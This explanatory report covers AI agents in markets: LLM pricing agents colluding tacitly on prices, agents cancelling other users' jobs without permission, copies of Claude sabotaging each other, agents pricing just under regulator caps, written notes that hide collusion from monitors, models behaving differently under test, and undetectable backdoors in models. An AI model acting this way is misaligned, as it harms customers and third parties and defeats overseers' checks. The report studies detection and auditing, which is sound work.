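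A loss that benefits someone else isn't proof of exploitation. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, and the owners of those jobs lost out. Yet these runs usually finished more valuable work overall. An agent that cancels a stranger's job to make room for a more urgent one may be inconsiderate, but it isn't necessarily exploiting a weakness.

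*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, November 2026) found that groups can waste capacity even when every agent has correct information. Nine agents, each with one job to finish before a deadline, chose simultaneously between a server with room for six jobs and one with room for two. All of them had just learned that the larger server was working again after a failure. If *m* agents choose the larger server and *b* the smaller, the group finishes min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2) jobs, so a split of seven and two finishes eight jobs, but nine and zero finishes only six. Four of the five models sent almost everyone to the larger server and finished about six. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller one and finished 4.9. With eight others at the larger server, an agent had a two-thirds chance of a place there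 and a guaranteed place at the smaller one, so switching would have helped it and selfishness doesn't explain the crowding. Giving each agent a different random number, with no advice on how to use it, made the choices of Gemini and GPT-6.1 Sol agents less alike and raised the total for each model to 7.25, but it made little difference to GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

Agents can make matters worse by seeing hostility where there is none. In another of Anthropic's tests, three copies of the same Claude model had orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and at first none knew about the others. Every model tested quickly assumed the other copies were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A company that wrongly accuses a supplier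 of cheating could start a similar fight.

### How could a principal detect exploitation?

Anthropic's method, running the same deal several times with different models, is the most direct. The shop's owner can't easily replay a live purchase, but she can have her agent buy from a test seller whose limit she sets at 60. Because she knows both limits, she can calculate how much of the surplus her agent wins. She can also assign real orders at random to two models and compare what they pay.

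She would need many negotiations to detect a small difference. Suppose the price of the same case of paper varies from one negotiation to the next with a standard deviation of 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 between two models, at the usual 5% significance level, she would need about 63 negotiations with each. That would take more than two years of weekly orders, but she could simulate them in an afternoon. She would need only a handful of negotiations with each model to detect a gap of 20.

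Different causes respond to different tests:

| Test | Her agent bargains badly | Someone manipulates it | Agents fail to coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a stronger model | The price falls | The price falls if the new model resists the trick | The result may not change |
| Remove the seller's prose but keep its price and terms | Little changes | The agent chooses differently or pays less | Little changes |
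| Work out who gained | The seller | The seller, or whoever planted the text | Often nobody |

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) expresses the result of the test in the second row in money, as the extra price that a marketing cue can offset. For example, if an agent treats paper at 89 with a "best seller" label as equal to the same paper at 85 without one, the label is worth 4 to the wholesaler. That figure needs to be read alongside the agent's sensitivity to price, since an agent that responds little to price will seem to value any label highly.

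The owner should also shuffle the order of the offers, because a preference for the first offer can look like a preference for a seller. *PriceBench* (2026) treats an agent's choices as preferences only if they stay consistent when the order changes.

Another warning sign is a price that rises and falls with the shop's own spending limit. The owner could test for this by setting the limit at 100 for some orders and 120 for others, at random. If her agent pays about 98 in the first case and 117 in the second, the wholesaler may be learning the limit. Or her agent may bargain less hard when it has more to spend, as well-funded buyers did in the consumer-market study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues. The message log can help her tell which, because it would show whether the agent gave away its limit and whether it countered the first offer or checked another supplier before accepting.

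Outside quotes help in the same way that overlapping reports helped expose the lying scout. If three wholesalers offer the paper at about 75 and her regular supplier's agent keeps getting 95, she has good reason to check the log. But this only works if the other quotes are competitive. If the wholesalers' agents are all keeping their prices high together, 95 will look normal.

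## Do competing firms' agents collude on prices?

Suppose two wholesalers supply every print shop in town, and each has an agent that sets its paper price once a week. Both agents charge 95, although competition would bring the price down to 75. The wholesalers would be running a cartel if they had agreed on 95. Economists call it tacit collusion when there is no agreement and each agent keeps its price high only because the other does.

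In experiments, agents running on language models often collude on prices without being told to and without exchanging messages. Using models from rival labs doesn't reliably prevent this. In the most direct test so far, some mixtures of models lowered prices and others raised them.

### When can a high price last?

Suppose each wholesaler earns 10 a week when both charge the high price and 6 when both charge the competitive price. A wholesaler that undercuts the other's high price earns 15 that week. If they competed only once, both would undercut, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But they compete every week, so each can punish the other later for undercutting. Suppose each charges the high price until one undercuts, then charges the competitive price forever.

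Whether this works depends on the discount factor, δ, which is what a wholesaler would accept today in place of 1 next week. Its two options are worth:

- **Keep the high price:** 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)
- **Undercut:** 15 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

The high price lasts if the first option is worth at least as much as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9δ, so δ must be at least 5/9. The general condition is:

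δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

Both wholesalers have to meet this condition. Suppose one has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.4. The patient one values continued high prices at 100 and undercutting at 69, so it wants the arrangement to last. The impatient one values high prices at 16.7 and undercutting at 19, so it undercuts in the first week. A patient rival that expects this has no reason to charge the high price.

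A wholesaler also has to notice that its rival has undercut it. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the condition for the case where a seller detects an undercut only with probability *q*. With the profits above, the condition is δ ≥ 5/(5 + 4*q*). If each wholesaler has a 50% chance of noticing, the threshold rises from 5/9 to 5/7.

Most firms would pass either test easily. A company that discounts next year's profit by 10% has a weekly discount factor of about 0.998, and the factor is even closer to 1 for an agent that changes prices every hour. But passing shows only that collusion can last. Charging the competitive price every week is also an equilibrium, so researchers need experiments to find out which equilibrium agents reach.

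### GPT-4 and the price war

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. Two firms each left their pricing to a separate GPT-4 agent for 300 rounds. The agents saw both firms' past prices, their own sales and profits, and notes they had written to themselves. Their prompts told them to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92. (Competition doesn't push the price all the way down to cost here because the two products differ slightly, so a small price cut wins only some of the rival's customers.)

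Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, and the agents charged more than 1.47 under both. One prompt included a repeated instruction not to undermine profitability, and the other included a statement that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither sentence looks like an invitation to collude, but the first led to higher prices, in some runs above even the monopoly price.

To find out why, the researchers searched the agents' notes for price wars. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned one, 221 were about avoiding it. The researchers then returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set a price again. Prices rose, so the notes affected behaviour. But the 239 sentences were among more than 88,000, so explicit worry about price wars probably isn't the whole explanation. The prices also fit a pattern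 of reward and punishment. When one agent cut its price, the other tended to cut too, and the effect faded over several rounds.

Telling the agents that earlier profit was better than later profit barely changed the average price, which was 1.685 with that instruction and 1.689 without it. This is not very surprising, since a mild preference for early profit would still leave δ well above the threshold.

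The result also held after two years of progress in models. When Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, or 22% above the competitive level.

### Two sellers that share a model

Older pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds or more to learn to collude, while GPT-4 needed about 100. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation that doesn't involve threats. Two sellers ask the same model whether to charge a high or a low price, and both follow its advice. Because the model has one leaning, the sellers tend to get the same answer. The lab periodically retrains the model on both sellers' results, which strengthens whichever advice earned more.

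Whether prices end up high or low depends on output fidelity, the probability that a recommendation matches the model's leaning. Suppose both sellers earn 3 if they price high and 2 if they price low, and when they differ, the low-priced seller earns 3.5 and the other 1.5. If fidelity is below about 79%, the sellers get different advice so often that pricing high earns less than pricing low, and the model learns to recommend low prices. At a fidelity of 90%, a model that initially leans towards high prices more than about 8% of the time ends up doing so about 92% of the time. Companies usually want consistent answers, so they turn down the randomness in a model's output, which raises fidelity and could unintentionally make collusion more likely.

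The proof covers two customers of one lab. If the wholesalers used different labs, neither lab would automatically learn what both had earned. Cao and Hu argue that the models might still have similar tendencies, because labs train on much of the same public text, use similar human feedback, and sometimes train small models to imitate a competitor's large one. That's plausible, but it concerns only the models' initial tendencies, and the feedback from shared retraining would be weaker or absent. Fish and colleagues' agents colluded without any such feedback, since OpenAI did not train on their queries.

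### How fragile is collusion?

Keppo and colleagues argue that collusion breaks down when competitors differ, as they usually do outside the laboratory. They ran most of their tests on a 32-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family and repeated some with GPT-5 mini. An impatient agent's prompt gave it a discount factor of 0, so that only the current round's profit counted. This table shows how far the average price was above the competitive level:

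| The two agents | DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% | 57% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% | 36% |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's past prices | 7% | 42% |
| Both impatient | About 0% | −29% |

Prices fell when one agent was less patient than the other, and also when one had less data, as the theory predicts. But prices were lower still when both agents were impatient, so impatience itself, rather than the difference between the agents, seems to be the cause. No test hid each agent's prices from the other, so it is hard to tell whether the inequality or the lack of data lowered prices. The impatient agents also ignored future profits entirely, which few real companies do.

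The GPT-5 mini results look even more robust. Both unequal pairs still charged more than the monopoly price, which was about 31% above the competitive price.

Adding sellers reduced overpricing, but by less than Keppo and colleagues report. Three agents settled at a price of 2.00 and four at 1.63. Five had not settled after 1,000 rounds, when the lowest price among them averaged 1.51. The paper reports the last two prices as 11% and 3% above the competitive price, but it uses the competitive price for two sellers. With the same demand, the competitive price would be about 1.33 for four sellers and 1.31 for five. The four agents' price was therefore about 23% above the competitive level, and the five agents' prices were at least 15% above it. Competition authorities should still welcome more sellers. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* likewise found that language models colluded in small auctions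 but competed as the number of bidders grew.

A difference in model size hardly affected how high prices went. When the 32-billion-parameter model faced a 14-billion-parameter one from the same family, prices were 21% above the competitive level, almost the same as for two large models, though they took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. The larger model's agent kept its price fairly steady, while the smaller model's agent tried different prices and then followed. A wholesaler with a cheaper model could therefore end up colluding with a better-equipped rival even if its own agent weren't capable of initiating the collusion.

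### Markets that mix labs

None of those pairs came from rival labs, but two other studies tested such pairs. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues had pairs of firms choose how much of several products to supply. They based the market on *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which agents divided the products between themselves without communicating. Three of the six pairs used the same model on both sides, and the other three paired models from different labs (OpenAI, Google and xAI). The mixed pairs colluded about as much as the same-model pairs.

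Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in one market and varied which labs' models they used. Each lab was represented by its cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. In the table, 0% means that sellers earned the competitive profit and 100% that they earned the monopoly profit:

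| Models behind the four sellers | Extra profit captured | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 of 20 |
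| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 of 20 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The most collusive market combined sellers using Google's model with sellers using Anthropic's. Adding Gemini sellers to a DeepSeek market also raised prices considerably. But the market with one seller from each lab had the lowest average price in the experiment, although three of its 20 runs ended with profits close to the monopoly level.

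The low price in that last market may be due to GPT-5 nano rather than variety. Its prices never settled, and sellers did poorly in every market that included it. No market combined three labs without GPT, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Apart from the four-lab market, no mixed market differed significantly from the average of its parent markets after correction for testing seven mixed markets. The result with Gemini and GPT even changed direction between two batches of runs.

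Opening prices explain much of the pattern. Gemini always started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stayed at the level they had reached. In four of the all-Gemini runs, however, prices settled at the opening price of 3.00. Those sellers earned less than half of what they would have earned by competing, yet they described a stable, cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

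The sellers' behavior doesn't look much like the strategy in the theory, which relies on punishing price cuts. After round 30, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller only 18%. The high prices seem to have lasted because the sellers made little effort to undercut each other. If three sellers held the monopoly price and the fourth cut its price to 1.50, the fourth's profit would rise from 0.20 to 0.34.

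Undercutting a rival slightly increased profits. In the markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79, and this six-cent difference gave DeepSeek clearly higher profits. Fish and colleagues had found a similar result with two GPT-4 agents on different prompts, where the agent with the lower price earned more.

Lee expects the ranking of models to go out of date within months. For a company choosing an agent, the more lasting lesson is that a model's behaviour against copies of itself is a poor guide to a mixed market. (The same was true of bargaining.)

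### What each agent gets to see

The software around a model can matter as much as which lab built it. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied two sellers of identical goods in a market where the lower price wins every customer, which is about the hardest setting in which to keep prices high. Agents that saw a full history of both sellers' prices and set a price every round still kept prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results, and updated a range of possible prices every 25 rounds, ended up with prices close to cost.

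The researchers then changed one feature at a time in a market with slightly different products. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full history with a summary had the largest effects, while having the agent name a range instead of one price made little difference. When they paired an agent that saw the full history with one that saw only a summary of its own results, the first sometimes set a high price and the second learned to sell just below it, and both prices could stay above cost.

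An aggressive competitor can break up collusion. Bichler and colleagues matched a full-history agent with a conventional learning program that always priced a step or two below it. The program took 71% of the two sellers' combined profit over 300 rounds, and the agent stopped charging the high price after about 200 rounds. Keppo and colleagues also found that when an agent faced Q-learning, an older trial-and-error learning method, prices never settled and were only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Rival labs' agents are much more alike than these pairs, since they all run on language models.

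Some language models compete hard even without such an opponent. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 priced above the competitive level in at least about 99% of rounds, but most of the open models priced below it. Claude Haiku 4.5 priced below it in about half of its rounds when the prompt stressed competition, and in almost none when it didn't. The claim that "AI agents collude" is therefore too broad unless it specifies the model, the prompt and the information the agent receives.

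### Telling agents not to collude

A company could tell its agent not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues tested this instruction, two patient GPT-5 mini agents cut their prices to 1.04, barely above cost. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, a written ban brought no reliable improvement, but an outside system that watched the market and imposed penalties reduced severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The agents in that experiment chose quantities of several products instead of a single price, which may partly explain why the ban's results differed between the two studies.

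Penalties and vetoes don't work equally well on every model, either. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, a workshop paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Anto and Vazquez tested three ways for a regulator to intervene in a two-seller market: recording the agents' prices, asking an agent to revise a price once, and vetoing a price.

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The veto brought prices to the competitive level |
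| DeepSeek-Chat V3 | The request to revise pushed prices below the competitive level |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Prices stayed above the competitive level under every intervention |

The agents' notes suggest a reason. GPT-5.4 mini treated the regulator's cap as a hard limit and priced just under it, while DeepSeek treated it as a target to exceed. Claude described the lower price in its notes as something it had discovered about the market. A regulator might therefore need a different intervention for each lab's model, and would first have to find out which model each seller used.

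### Detecting collusion from prices

The print shop's owner can see that both wholesalers charge 95, but this is weak evidence of collusion because both might have paid more for paper that month. An investigator could estimate the wholesalers' costs and the demand for paper, calculate the competitive price, and compare it with 95. Profits alone can be misleading. The firms in Lee's all-GPT market earned less than competitive profits even though their customers paid more than a monopolist would have charged.

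Another approach is to look for profit that a seller passed up. In the earlier example, a wholesaler that keeps the high price earns 10 a week when it could have earned 15 that week by undercutting. Under competition, it could not have raised its profit by changing its price. Economists call the missed profit regret, and Cao and Hu cite an auditing method that Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) based on it. Persistent regret suggests either collusion or bad pricing, so investigators can use it to decide which sellers to examine.

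Whether low regret rules out high prices depends on the kind of regret. The simplest test checks whether one fixed price would have earned more than the prices the seller actually charged. Bichler and colleagues note that sellers can pass this test while keeping prices high. A stricter test checks, for each price the seller used, whether replacing it with another would have earned more. In their market, two sellers that pass the stricter test can earn at most the profit from pricing one small step above cost.

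An investigator can also look for retaliation, as Fish and colleagues did when they measured how one agent responded to the other's price cuts. But this test would have missed much of the collusion in Lee's experiment, where sellers seldom responded to price cuts once they had settled. The test also fails if the threat of a price war deters all price cuts, because the price record then contains no retaliation to find.

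Changes in software can provide better evidence. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that had a single local competitor. Margins rose by 28% after both stations adopted pricing software, according to Cao and Hu, but Lee adds that they didn't rise when only one did. If the wholesalers' prices had jumped the month after the second one installed an agent, with no change in costs, the shop's owner would have good reason to complain. (The petrol stations' software predated pricing agents built on language models.)

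Agents' notes are of limited use for detecting collusion, even to a regulator with the power to demand them. Words about cooperating or coordinating appeared in roughly half of the notes from Lee's Gemini and Claude agents, but in only 0.5% of those from the GPT agents, which had the highest prices. *Faithful yet Collusive* concludes that monitoring agents' written reasoning can't detect collusion. Anto and Vazquez also found that no single kind of text reliably revealed an agent's strategy, although a mandatory yes-or-no disclosure was clearer than the agent's private notes or public explanations.

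### Parallel prices without an agreement

Competition law is mainly about agreements. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law bans agreements and "concerted practices" between firms. Two wholesalers that watch each other's public prices and respond independently usually break neither law, however much the print shop pays. Courts look for more, such as a meeting, a message or a shared scheme. For this reason, Bichler and colleagues write about high prices and avoid the word "collusion".

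Messages between agents may supply that missing evidence. Agents couldn't exchange messages in most of the pricing experiments, but A2A lets competitors' agents do so. Cao and Hu cite tests in which language models agreed on prices within 30 rounds when they could communicate, but took up to 400 rounds to reach collusive prices when they couldn't. If one wholesaler's agent wrote "let's both stay at 95" and a competitor's agent accepted, a court could well treat that as an agreement between the companies, even if no employee had read the messages. A wholesaler would be wise to block its agent from discussing future prices with competitors.

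Sharing data through a common supplier is also risky. The US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted the use of competitors' non-public information. It would be harder to bring a case against two wholesalers that happened to choose the same lab's model and shared no data. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) shows that similar models can hurt consumers by making competitors' prices move together. Whether this is legal depends on how the similarity came about. A company that picks a model because its competitors use it, hoping to stabilise prices, is in a much weaker legal position than one that picks it for its accuracy.

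Enforcers don't accept ignorance as a defence. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Yet a company could take every sensible precaution, including questioning the model, and still take part in collusion. When GPT-4 was asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the response was that it wouldn't.

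It's also unclear whether an authority should pursue the company whose agents led prices up or the one that profited more. In Lee's markets with both companies' agents, Gemini's sellers kept prices up, but DeepSeek's sellers charged slightly less and made more money from the higher prices.

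## Can one side check how the other's agent would behave in other circumstances?

Suppose the wholesaler's agent quotes 85 for the case of paper and promises to hold the price until noon. At eleven it learns that the town's other wholesaler has run out, so the print shop can't buy the paper elsewhere. Would the agent still sell at 85, or would it find a reason to ask for 99? A signature on the quote shows who made it, and the shop's spending cap limits the damage, but neither shows whether the agent would keep its promise.

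One side can look at the record of the other's agent, test the agent, find out which model it uses, and ask for proof of what software ran. These checks help, but none can yet establish what the agent would do in a situation that hasn't come up.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the shop has bought from this agent every week for a year, and the agent has honoured all 52 quotes. Assume that each quote has the same unknown chance *p* of failing, independently of the others. The chance of *n* clean deals in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, the shop can rule out any *p* that would have made its clean record less than 5% likely:

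(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 52 clean deals, the failure rate could still be almost 6%. The shop would need 300 clean deals to bring the limit down to 1%, and 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%.

This limit applies only to situations like those in the record. Suppose the agent always breaks its word when the buyer has no alternative, and the shop is in that position for one order in a hundred. The agent would still have a 59% chance of getting through 52 orders without a failure. The shop would be right that the overall failure rate is below 6%, since it's actually 1%, but the agent would fail on every order placed while the other wholesaler was out of stock.

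The shop could instead stage the situation in 300 test conversations. In each one, its agent would accept a quote, mention that the other supplier has run out, and check whether the wholesaler's agent keeps to the price. If it did every time, the shop could put the failure rate in that situation below 1%. But models can act differently when they recognise a test, and this one would be easy to recognise because the same customer would report losing its other supplier 300 times and never take delivery. The wholesaler could provide a separate copy of the agent for testing, but the shop would then need to know that the copy matched the agent taking real orders.

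The shop also has to think of the right situation to test. If the agent's behaviour could depend on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the customer is new or the quarter is about to end, there are about a million combinations. Running 300 trials of each would take over 300 million conversations. Testers can usually assume that most combinations don't matter, but that is unsafe with an agent designed to cheat.

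### Undetectable backdoors

Someone could design an agent with hidden behavior that no feasible amount of testing would reveal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

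One of their constructions works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The company adds a check for whether small details of the application encode a valid signature on the rest of it. If they do, the model gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Only the company has the private key, so the bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application that the altered model treats differently. The proof therefore relies on the assumption that nobody can forge the signatures in a reasonable time, as does most of the internet's security.

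Similarly, a wholesaler could in principle use an agent that honours every quote unless a stock number in its data contains a secret code. The wholesaler would insert the code when it wanted to raise a price, and the shop's tests would never contain it.

Even if the shop fully inspected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it might still miss a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this can happen, but only for two simple kinds of model. One uses a technique called random Fourier features, and the other is a neural network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems involving lattices or hidden clusters in random networks.

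*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to some deeper networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the altered network from an unaltered one. Unlike the earlier backdoor, this one lets the trainer find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same.

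Neither result covers the large language models behind commercial agents. Bogdanov and colleagues cite a 2024 construction that covers some language models, but they consider it far from practical. So these results are no reason to suspect a particular wholesaler, and existing detection methods may still catch cruder backdoors. But because of the signature construction, the shop can't treat a long series of clean tests as proof that no backdoor exists.

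Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a company could instead prove that it followed an agreed training procedure, with someone else supplying the random numbers. The proof would take much more computing than the training, and it helps only if both sides can agree on the procedure beforehand.

### Which model is behind the agent?

If the shop knew which model the wholesaler's agent ran on, it could test that model privately as often as it liked. But the wholesaler itself may not be sure which model that is, because it may buy access through another company. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the substitutions such a company might make, including a smaller model from the same family, a compressed version, and a different lab's model.

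Statistical tests can detect many of these substitutions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to a service and to a trusted copy of the model, then count the positions at which pairs of answers have the same character. They combine the average counts into a distance:

distance = (match within the service's answers) + (match within the trusted copy's answers) − 2 × (match between the two sets)

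A large distance suggests that the two sets of answers came from different models. With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected compression and hidden watermarks with a median success rate of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than $1. Some of the differences may have come from compression or software errors instead of a swapped model.

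Newer tests are cheaper and more accurate. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they choose most often. They ask five such questions 50 times each. Across four models they examined closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit.

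Model substitution is a problem in at least one part of the market. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's service but about 37% through the resellers. These resellers don't disclose where they get their access, so the failure rate is probably much lower among established suppliers.

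These tests work less well on a finished agent because its builder has given the model instructions. When Miao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol a persona or made other large changes to its settings, their test flagged it every time, even though it was still the right model. Even a neutral instruction sometimes triggered a flag. An honest wholesaler's agent with a page of sales instructions would probably fail, and the test can't distinguish a new prompt from a new model. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for more of the legitimate variation between services, but it was tested on plain services rather than agents with a job to do. It met its false-alarm standard on all 26 honest services and could detect a service that swapped the model in as few as 10% of its replies.

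The wholesaler's agent may also refuse to choose a colour 50 times, or a dishonest company may recognise the questions and send only those to the right model. The shop would do better to ask the wholesaler for direct access to the model.

Passing a test once doesn't prove that the model will stay the same, as Zhang and colleagues point out. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to monitor a service for changes using the probabilities that its model assigns to possible next words. The method can detect a single step of additional training. However, in that study, only 23% of the services accessible through OpenRouter, a large gateway to models, provided these probabilities. Agents that communicate over A2A normally send only finished messages, without these probabilities.

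### Remote attestation

The wholesaler could use special hardware to show the shop what software its agent runs. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe how remote attestation works:

1. The wholesaler loads its program into a protected area of a computer, called a trusted execution environment. The rest of the computer can't alter the program there.
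2. As the program loads, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of its code, called a measurement.
3. The program receives the shop's message, produces a reply and requests a report. The report contains the measurement and a fingerprint of the two messages, and the platform signs it with a key that the wholesaler can't use.
4. The shop checks the signature with the platform's public key. It then computes the expected measurement from the published code, and checks that both fingerprints match.

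Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud. They simulated 210 attacks by altering the code, the report or the reply, and the check caught all of them. Running inside the protected area made the system 25% to 38% slower, and each report took another tenth of a second.

Their report covered only a small part of the agent, however. It showed that a public guardrail, a program that screens an agent's messages, had run. The developer's own agent stayed secret and wasn't part of the measurement, and the model, GPT-5.1, ran elsewhere. Guardrails also make mistakes. The content filter in the experiment caught only 54% of unsafe material, and Jin and colleagues warn against advertising this kind of report as proof of safety. (For a promise to hold a price, a few lines of ordinary code could block any higher quote before noon, but that would enforce the promise instead of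 predicting what the agent would do.)

The wholesaler could also include the model if it ran one on its own hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the main processor and the Nvidia graphics chips each produce a report, and the links between them are encrypted. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the encrypted link adds less than 7% to the work of running a model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion.

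A measurement is a string of characters, so to interpret it the shop needs either the code behind it or an auditor who has read that code. Disclosure is the harder problem, because the wholesaler won't want to reveal instructions that may contain its limit of 60. The shop must also trust the chip maker's keys and security.

Even an unexplained measurement is useful. If the test copy and the live agent have the same measurement, the shop knows that it tested the same measured software. If the measurement later changes, the shop knows to repeat its tests. But the measurement covers what the machine loaded at launch, and *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that an agent's memory, tools and links to other agents may be outside the protected area.

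### Proofs of inference

A proof of inference gives similar evidence without relying on a chip maker. Inference means running a trained model on an input. The aim, as Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes it, is for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response. In outline, it works like this:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short code that fixes them so that it can't substitute others later.
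2. Engineers convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Ordinary models round numbers slightly differently on different machines, and a proof needs every step to have one exact answer.
3. The provider runs the model on the input and commits to the intermediate results.
4. The proof system turns the steps into equations and checks them at random points that the provider couldn't predict.
5. The shop checks the finished proof without having the weights or running the model.

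Most of a model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a random check can verify a multiplication with far less computation than repeating it. To check that tables *A* and *B* multiply to give *C*, you can pick a random list of numbers *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this check.

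A zero-knowledge proof also hides the weights and other private data. This matters to a lab that sells access to its model, because a competitor could otherwise learn about the model from the proofs.

Proofs of inference used to be too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove each pass of a model with 13 billion parameters. Proving a reply of 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) would have taken about 18 days. By late 2026, published systems needed about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

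Two recent systems handle large models. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents one and compares it with the other, Anthropic's FlashProve:

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters |
| What one proof covers | A whole reply | By default, one token |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens a second, in batches |
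| Work compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 70 to 95 times |
| Size of a proof | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 MB |
| Hides the weights? | No | Yes |

The figure for FlashProve's extra work comes from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). FlashProve's speed includes both the tokens the model reads and those it writes, and a single request takes longer. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a checking method that needs less computation, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt, and that checking the proof takes about 21 seconds.

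Proofs already cost little enough for some sales. Solberg puts a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, less than a tenth of a percent of an 85-dollar order. Waiting a minute and a half would be annoying after every message but acceptable once, before payment.

The bigger obstacle is that the wholesaler would have to use the whole-number version of the model. Sable's version chooses the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time, although Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models score close to the originals on standard tests. Both systems also produced proofs for models whose weights are public. If the wholesaler's agent ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini, the lab would have to produce the proofs, because the wholesaler doesn't have the weights.

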